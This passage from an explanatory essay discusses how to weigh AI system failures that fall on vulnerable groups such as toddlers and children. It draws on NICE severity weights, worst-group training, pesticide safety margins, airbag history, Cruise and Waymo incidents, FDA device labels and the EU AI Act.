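Public decisions in England already use harm weights. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to buy. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. According to NICE (2026), a treatment should normally cost no more than £25,000 to £35,000 for each QALY gained.

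Since 2022, NICE has multiplied the QALYs that people with severe conditions gain by 1.2 or 1.7. To choose the weight, it calculates how much future health patients lose even with current care, both as a number of QALYs and as a share of what people of their age and sex can expect. It then uses whichever measure gives the higher weight (Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*).

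| Future health lost with current care | Weight |
|---|---|
| Less than 12 QALYs and less than 85% | 1 |
| 12 to 18 QALYs, or 85% to 95% | 1.2 |
| At least 18 QALYs, or at least 95% | 1.7 |

With a weight of 1.7, NICE can accept a treatment that costs up to £59,500 per unweighted QALY. *NICE's new methods* points out that such weights make some people's QALYs count for more than other people's.

The two measures treat age differently. A five-year-old qualifies for the 1.2 weight after losing about half of their expected future health, because that amounts to 12 discounted QALYs. From about the age of 62, people have fewer than 12 QALYs left and can qualify only by losing at least 85% of them. In the decisions that Wailoo and colleagues examined, every group of patients who had lost more than 18 QALYs had a starting age below 20. The percentage rule lets older people qualify, and it most often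 applies between the ages of 40 and 65.

NICE's severity weights don't count lost health twice, because QALYs measure how much health a treatment adds, while the weights depend on how badly off patients are without it. This is a simple form of the Priority View, with two steps in place of a smooth curve. Defending the weights on the grounds that severe disease takes away more years, and that treating it therefore restores more, would be double counting, because QALYs already include the years restored.

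However, NICE chose these severity weights to keep the average weight about the same, rather than deriving them from an ethical theory. They replaced an older weight of about 1.7 for people near the end of life. The average was 1.116 in the earlier decisions and 1.125 in the later ones. According to a NICE board paper, NICE will investigate if the average falls below 1.10 for two quarters in a row.

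It is uncertain whether the public agrees with the weights. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* reports survey results that don't match them. However, the drug industry's trade association, whose members would gain from higher weights, took part in related work. The main phase of a larger study began in January 2026, and results are expected by the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026).

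If toddlers' and adults' injuries were equally severe, a harm weight of 1.7 would not be enough to choose B over A. If toddler injuries were twice as severe, each would count as 3.4 adult injuries, and B would be the better choice. NICE's figure is only a loose guide here because it is for sharing out benefits. Someone who thinks causing new injuries is worse than failing to prevent ones that would have happened anyway could defend a higher weight for the fleet.

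### Training for the worst group

Developers build similar choices into a model when they train it. Ordinary training minimises the average error, or *loss*, over all examples, so toddlers have little influence on the result. A developer can instead multiply the loss on toddlers by a harm weight, or minimise the loss of whichever group does worst:

minimise over all models the largest of *L*₁, *L*₂, ..., *L*ₖ

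Here *L*₁ to *L*ₖ are the average losses of the *k* groups. In practice, the training program keeps increasing the weight of the group with the highest loss. This is maximin applied to groups, and it has the same weakness, which is that the worst-off group gets unlimited priority. If one group is hard for any model, such as people filmed in near darkness, training can greatly reduce accuracy for the other groups while barely improving it for that one.

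Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, who published a well-known version of the method in 2019, found that it often fails in large neural networks. Such a network can fit every training example almost perfectly, including the toddlers, so no group appears to be doing badly until the network is tested on new images. When the researchers also restricted how closely the network could fit its training data, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points in their tests. GEORGE, the program that found unlabelled groups of skin lesions, uses the same objective to retrain a model on the groups it finds.

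Another approach is to penalise the gap between groups, but this can lead a developer to make things worse. Suppose system C is as good as B for toddlers but injures adults at the toddlers' rate of 0.20%. It injures 40 toddlers and 1,960 adults. C has no gap between the groups, but it injures 1,160 more adults than B and no fewer toddlers. A program that only minimises the gap would choose C. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell warned in 2023 that many methods for making machine learning fair reach equality partly by lowering performance for groups that were doing well.

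Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, it would be better in one way if all sighted people went blind, even though no blind person would gain. Most egalitarians answer that they also care about wellbeing, so they would never recommend such a change. Parfit (2012) replies that a theory still shouldn't imply that the change is good in any respect. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection.

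A developer can avoid the practical problem without settling that debate. C is worse than B for adults and no better for toddlers, so adding up losses with a positive weight for every group always ranks B above C. The worst-group objective alone ranks them equally, because toddlers are the worst-off group in B and have the same risk in C. A developer who uses that objective needs a second rule that breaks ties in favour of the system that is better for the other groups.

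The groups also have to match the way the system fails. If the developer enters toddlers as a single group, a version of B that spreads its 40 injuries evenly scores the same on the objective as one in which 30 of them happen to the shortest children.

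## Deciding whether and how to deploy: margins, exclusions and legal duties

A company that suspects a failure threshold inside a vulnerable group can repair the system, limit its use, or release it and watch what happens. Each choice burdens different people.

| Option | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the system before release | Data collection, retraining and delay | The company, and people whom an earlier release would have helped |
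| Require a minimum performance for each group | Large tests of small groups | The company, and the people who take part in the tests |
| Keep a safety margin | Lost use near the threshold | Members of the group whom the system would have served well |
| Restrict where, when or for whom it runs | Lost service | Customers, and sometimes the group itself |
| Hand uncertain cases to a human | Staff and waiting time | The company, and people whom the system fails without appearing uncertain |
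| Release, monitor and withdraw if necessary | Harm before anyone reacts | People on the wrong side of the threshold |

### Repairs and minimum standards

Repairing the system is the only option that removes the failures rather than avoiding or catching them. It is promising when the input contains the information the system needs. For example, the lung-outlining software improved greatly on children under two after its developers adapted it to that age group.

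Delaying release can also cause harm. In the fleet example, system A injures 500 adults and 150 toddlers a year, compared with 950 adults and 50 toddlers for human drivers. If a six-month repair would cut A's toddler injuries to 50 a year, keeping the human drivers during the repair would injure 50 fewer toddlers but 225 more adults than releasing A at once. Waiting is therefore better only if a toddler's injury is given more than 4.5 times the weight of an adult's.

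A regulator can instead set a minimum success rate that every group must reach. Suppose it requires the invented detector to succeed with 95% of toddlers. With the threshold at 80 cm, the detector would pass with 96.7%, even though it fails with one in five of the shortest children. The regulator could prevent this by applying the minimum to each band of heights.

The rule must also specify who has to prove what. A small test without failures is weak proof. If the regulator wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the company must test 59 toddlers in each height band without a failure. The cheapest way to satisfy such a rule may be to exclude the group from the system's intended use, as some medical device makers do with children.

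### The tenfold margin for children

US pesticide law contains a safety margin specifically for a vulnerable group. In 1993 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned that limits based on adults might not protect children. Congress responded with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically calculates a limit as follows:

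1. It finds the highest daily dose that caused no observed harm in animals, for example 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.
2. It divides by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than the animals, which gives 1 milligram.
3. It divides by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives 0.1.
4. It divides by a further 10 to protect infants and children, which gives 0.01.

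The agency may use a different margin in the last step only if reliable data show that it will be safe for infants and children. It often reduces the extra factor to 3 or 1 when it has good estimates of what children eat and studies of young animals that show no special sensitivity. In its 2014 assessment of the insecticide chlorpyrifos, the agency kept the full factor, partly because studies had linked exposure before birth to problems in children's development.

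Olga Naidenko of the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for stricter limits, found in 2020 that the EPA had not applied the full factor in most of its recent assessments of pesticides other than organophosphates, the class that includes chlorpyrifos. The agency may be waiving the margin too easily, or the law may be working as intended, since companies now have a reason to produce data on the young.

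A tenfold margin could apply to a failure rate, though not to height, since ten times 80 cm is 8 metres. If a regulator accepts a failure rate of 0.1% for adults, it could require 0.01% for toddlers by default. By the rule of three, a company would have to test about 30,000 toddlers without a failure to demonstrate that rate, so few companies could meet the default by testing alone. The burden of proof is probably the part of the pesticide rule most worth copying. The stricter limit applies until someone has tested the system on children, so a company gains nothing by avoiding those tests.

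Testers can base the margin for height on how precisely they know the threshold. Suppose their best estimate is 80 cm and they want 95% confidence that the true threshold is below the shortest height they allow. The margin they add to 80 cm is then 1.645 times the standard deviation of the estimate.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Shortest height allowed | Toddlers excluded | Excluded although served well, if the threshold is 80 cm |
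|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 81.6 cm | 21% | 5% |
| 4 cm | 86.6 cm | 43% | 27% |
| 8 cm | 93.2 cm | 74% | 58% |

The margin for the least precise estimate excludes more than half of all toddlers for no benefit. Better testing reduces that loss without lowering the confidence level.

### How airbags killed children

Airbags are a well-documented case of a safety device that helped most people and endangered a small group. By April 2000, airbags had saved about 5,300 people in front seats and killed 158, including 92 children, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

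The federal crash test contributed to the danger that passenger airbags posed to children. It required cars to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash, so manufacturers fitted bags that inflated with great force. An adult sitting well back usually hit the bag after it had finished inflating, but a baby in a rear-facing seat was right next to it as it inflated. Braking before the crash could also throw an unbelted child against the dashboard just as the bag came out. Elisa Braver and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in 1997 that passenger airbags reduced deaths among front passengers in frontal crashes by 18%, but increased them by 34% among children under 10.

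The regulator began with measures that didn't require new cars. It put stronger warnings in vehicles and urged parents to seat children under 13 in the back. In 1997 it changed the test so that manufacturers could install less forceful airbags, and from 1998 some owners could have an on-off switch fitted, for example if they had no back seat for a child. A rule issued in 2000 added tests with dummies representing a small woman and children aged one, three and six. Between 2003 and 2006, manufacturers phased in cars that met this rule. A car could pass the child tests if its airbag switched off for a small passenger or inflated gently.

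Child deaths from airbags fell to almost none within about a decade. NHTSA's 2006 evaluation found that the less forceful bags had greatly reduced the danger to children without a detectable loss of protection for teenagers and adults. The agency estimated that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. Banning them in the 1990s would have led to far more deaths than it prevented, but so would accepting the children's deaths as unavoidable.

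The repair created a new operating cut-off, because many cars weigh the passenger to decide whether to switch the airbag off. The crash-test dummy for a six-year-old weighs about 23 kg and the one for a small woman about 49 kg, so manufacturers have to choose what happens in between. A cut-off near 49 kg could leave a small adult without an airbag, and one near 23 kg could expose an eight-year-old to it.

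### Cruise's daytime cars

A carmaker can switch off an airbag for one seat, but a robotaxi company can't keep toddlers off the street, so it can only change where and when its cars drive. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, tried this in 2023, according to internal documents described in The Intercept's *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children* (2023).

Cruise noted in its safety assessments that its cars might not take extra care around children, partly because the company had no precise software for recognising them. It also had little data on children who fall over, ride bicycles or suddenly run from an adult. After one set of simulations, staff could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit a small child. After attempts to improve the software, it missed children more often than before in some simulated tests.

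In one test drive, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy and still hit it with its side mirror at 28 mph. The failure came after detection, when the car chose its speed and path, so measuring the detector's threshold could not have revealed it.

Cruise responded by running fewer driverless cars in the daytime, when more children are out, and an internal memo described this as effective at reducing the overall risk. The arithmetic is plausible. If 90% of the invented detector's encounters with toddlers happen by day, halving the daytime traffic cuts those encounters by 45%. With the threshold at 88 cm, failures fall from 2,010 to about 1,100 a year. But each toddler the cars still encounter is in as much danger as before, and perhaps more if the company moves cars from day to night, when older pedestrian detectors missed children more often.

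The restriction burdened Cruise and its daytime passengers, and the remaining risk fell on children who did not use robotaxis. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Intercept that Cruise should have kept human safety drivers in the cars while the problem lasted. That would have protected children at all hours, but Cruise would have had to pay drivers for every car.

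Cruise replied that it was inaccurate to claim its cars didn't detect children or take appropriate care around them. It acknowledged that in simulations its cars had sometimes lost track of children at the roadside, and said it had fixed the problem. It estimated that its cars would hit a child once every 300 million miles and reported no such collision on the road.

That estimate can't have come from counting collisions. By the rule of three, a million miles without a collision rules out only rates above about one in 330,000 miles. Ruling out a rate of one in 300 million would take about 900 million miles. The estimate must depend heavily on a model of how near misses become collisions. According to the internal documents, Cruise was also failing to meet its own goal of being as safe around children as an average Uber driver, while it told the public that its cars performed better than humans.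 Both claims could be true if the public comparison covered all collisions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Medical devices that don't mention age

Restricting a medical device by age should be easier because the hospital knows the patient's age, but the device's label often doesn't mention age. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined the 952 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed by November 2024. Only 42 (4.4%) had labels that specified patients between 0 and 17, and these included just five distinct products exclusively for children. Another 102 labels referred to all ages in general terms. About 60% of labels did not mention age.

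The word "paediatric" can mislead, because the FDA's device centre applies it to anyone under 22. Of the 116 devices that qualified under that definition, 74 were for young adults aged 18 or over.

A device labelled for use in children may not have been tested on them. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI devices labelled for paediatric use in 2024. The makers of 28 had included children in their validation data, and the makers of 22 had used only adults. There was no information for the other 99, so at least one in seven of the devices had been validated only on adults.

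A label that excludes children doesn't prevent doctors from using a device on them. US law allows doctors to use a legally marketed device on patients outside its label, and doctors who treat children often have to because there is no children's version. Triage software, which sorts scans by urgency, may also process every scan in a hospital unless someone sets it to skip children's. According to Laborie and colleagues, the American College of Radiology warned in 2022 that triage software trained on adults could give important findings in children a lower priority and so delay treatment.

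An effective exclusion can also harm the group it excludes. An adults-only label on X-ray software protects the manufacturer from blame whether or not it helps infants. When an infant has a chest X-ray at night in a hospital without a children's radiologist, the alternative to the software is the doctor on duty. If the software misreads about a quarter of infants' X-rays and the doctor about a tenth, a ban on using the software for infants protects the infant. But if the doctor misreads about a third, the ban takes away the more accurate reader.

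Exclusion can also become permanent. A company that never uses its system on children collects no data from them, so it never learns enough to include them. Cruise had a version of this problem. According to its documents, it could barely estimate the risk, partly because it had few encounters with children. Zapotoczny and colleagues found only seven device makers that had later extended a label to children. The FDA also took longer to review devices labelled for children, with a median of 162 days compared with 134 for others, though this delay is a small deterrent compared with the cost of collecting the data.

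A more informative label would state the ages at which the maker tested the device and the error rate for each. A doctor could then decide whether a less accurate device is better than none. Six of the labels that Zapotoczny and colleagues examined gave body measurements, such as "over 10 kg and 110 cm", with or instead of an age range. Body measurements describe the limit better than age does when the device's performance depends on body size.

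### When the system hands over to a human

A developer can let a system abstain, which means referring low-confidence cases to a person. This works well when a difficult case scores close to the operating cut-off, as with the ill children the coeliac disease model missed. It works badly for people far beyond the failure threshold, because the system gives wrong outputs for them with high confidence.

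The detector whose scores fall with height shows why. It reports a pedestrian when the score is above 0.50. Suppose it hands over every case that scores between 0.45 and 0.55.

| Height | Missed without handover | Handed over | Missed among cases it still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 95 cm | 16% | 48% | 4% |
| 90 cm | 50% | 68% | 50% |
| 85 cm | 84% | 48% | 96% |
| 80 cm | 98% | 16% | 99.8% |

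The detector's decisions become more accurate for people taller than 90 cm and less accurate for those who are shorter. At 80 cm, only 16% of cases reach a human, the same share as at 100 cm. The handover helps some short children, since the share missed with no human involved falls from 98% to 84% at 80 cm. But it helps them much less than an operator would expect from the improved average.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in real models. The researchers tested models on five image and text datasets and let them abstain on the cases where they were least confident. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups widened and accuracy for some groups fell. Their mathematical analysis explains the turning point in the table. Under fairly general assumptions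 about the scores, abstaining helps a group if the model was already right about more than half of the group's members, and hurts it otherwise. When the researchers used models trained to be similarly accurate for every group, abstaining helped every group. A developer should therefore repair the worst failures before relying on handovers.

Abstention can also exclude people. If a speech recogniser passes nearly all the commands of a person with severe dysarthria to a human helper, and no helper is available, that person has no service.

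Handing a decision to a human can also replace a correct response with a wrong one. On 12 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights. Its system then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

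### Waymo's record and the school buses

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the best published evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) in 270 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These are the company's own figures, though Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed. Analysts quoted in that article note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

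The announcement gives no separate figure for children, but the total limits how many could have been injured. A 93% reduction leaves 7 pedestrian injury crashes for every 100 with human drivers. If at least 7 of the human drivers' 100 involve children, Waymo cannot be injuring children more often than humans do. But if only 1 of the 100 involves a toddler, Waymo could be injuring anywhere from no toddlers to seven times as many as human drivers do. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records up to January 2026 showed two cases of a Waymo car making contact with a child. That is too few for a reliable rate, but it is some evidence against a large excess of injuries to children hidden in the total.

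Waymo has nevertheless had repeated trouble around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, traces the problem to a software update released in August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on before it had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that drove around a bus on 22 September and passed close to children getting off.

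Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the last car's update. Going back to the previous software might have ended the behaviour sooner, but it would have undone whatever the new release improved.

In the meantime, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were going to and from school. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, the district told Reuters that Waymo had refused. Stopping for two hours on each of 180 school days would take the cars off the road for about 4% of the hours in a year, though probably including some of the busiest.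 Some passengers, including people who can't drive, would have lost trips. That seems a modest loss to accept for keeping the cars out of the situation in which they were failing until the company had shown that the fix worked.

Incidents continued after the fix. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found the fix inadequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported the update complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, and that Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

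"Most of the incidents" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and the period afterwards could include up to eight months of school. With eight months, equal counts before and after would mean that the monthly rate had fallen by about three-quarters. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus. The counts still show that the cars kept passing buses, and the Austin incident in January suggests one reason. Waymo had changed when the car determines that it is in the way, which doesn't help if a remote worker tells it that the bus has no active signals.

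Human drivers are a poor standard here. Five of them passed the same bus in Austin that morning, but each made an individual mistake, while a fault in Waymo's software can recur in thousands of cars.

### Would a careful driver have hit the child?

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road between two stopped vehicles, and her injuries were minor, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, after leaving an adjacent 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier.

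Waymo says the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and that in its computer model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the impact at 14 mph would have had more than five times the energy. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman objects that a careful driver would already have slowed down in the confusion of the school drop-off or taken another route.

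Waymo's baseline starts with a human driver already travelling at 17 mph when the girl appears, while Koopman's starts earlier, so the driver has time to consider the whole street. Steady braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6², or 253. At 15 mph the square is only 225, so a car braking from that speed, at the same place and equally hard, would have stopped before it reached her. This calculation is rough, because it relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed and a slower car would have arrived at a different moment. Still, driving 2 mph slower beforehand could have mattered more than the car's quick reaction.

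Billy Riggs, who studies self-driving cars at the University of San Francisco, partly defended Waymo to KQED. Its cars obey the speed limit near schools, unlike many human drivers, and a faster car would have hurt the girl more. So Waymo may well have done better than a typical driver and worse than a careful one. NHTSA is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution with a school and young pedestrians nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The NTSB's preliminary account does not give a probable cause.

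The school-bus incidents and this collision are not evidence of a failure threshold in height or age. They happened where children are present, and Waymo says that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. Failure may depend instead on how strongly the surroundings suggest that an unseen child could appear. Testers could add parked cars, a crossing guard or a stopped bus to a simulation and check how early the car slows down.

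### Noticing a threshold after release

How quickly a company can withdraw a faulty system depends on what it counts. Suppose an update raises the invented detector's threshold from 80 to 88 cm, so failures with toddlers rise from 650 to 2,010 a year. If the operator reviews recorded images and counts every miss, the weekly number rises from about 12 to 39, and the change is obvious within a week or two.

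Suppose the operator relies on complaints, and one miss in 100 leads to a complaint. The change would raise the expected number of complaints over three months from 1.6 to about five. An alarm set at five complaints would go off by mistake in 2.5% of three-month periods without the change, and would catch the change only 56% of the time. By the end of the three months, there would have been 340 extra misses.

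The operator should also decide before release what number will trigger a withdrawal, because afterwards it will have customers and revenue to lose, and a handful of complaints will be easy to explain away. For small groups, it makes sense to set a low threshold for starting an investigation and to withdraw the system only if the investigation confirms the problem.

### What the law requires

Article 9(9) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether a system is "likely to have an adverse impact on persons under the age of 18" and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. This is part of a wider duty to manage risks. Providers must also use suitably representative data, tell users how well the system performs for specific groups where appropriate, and monitor the system after release. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days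 after a death.

These duties would require a provider to consider toddlers, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate for them and doesn't require tests by height. A provider that treated children as one group and found good average performance could argue that it had complied. The words "as appropriate" also let the provider decide which other groups to examine.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to most AI in medical devices, but not directly to AI in cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle laws. A general chatbot that talks to people in crisis is not normally a high-risk system. A separate article, which has applied since February 2025, bans systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It would not cover a detector that misses short people, because that failure is not exploitation.

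The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

In the United States, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends that companies report performance separately for groups defined by factors such as age, sex, race and severity of disease, with confidence intervals. Such guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignores it risks questions and delay. Zapotoczny and colleagues point out that the binding rules on device labels, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions about age. They consider this a likely reason why device labels are so inconsistent.

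Carmakers and robotaxi companies don't need NHTSA's approval before they put new driving software on US roads, so the agency learned of the school-bus problem from a news report of the Atlanta incident. It can investigate after the software is in use and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. States can act earlier by requiring permits, which they can also suspend, as California did with Cruise's in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

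Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The law sets no success rate, so an operator could comply with a chatbot that responds well to explicit statements but misses most users who only hint at suicidal thoughts.
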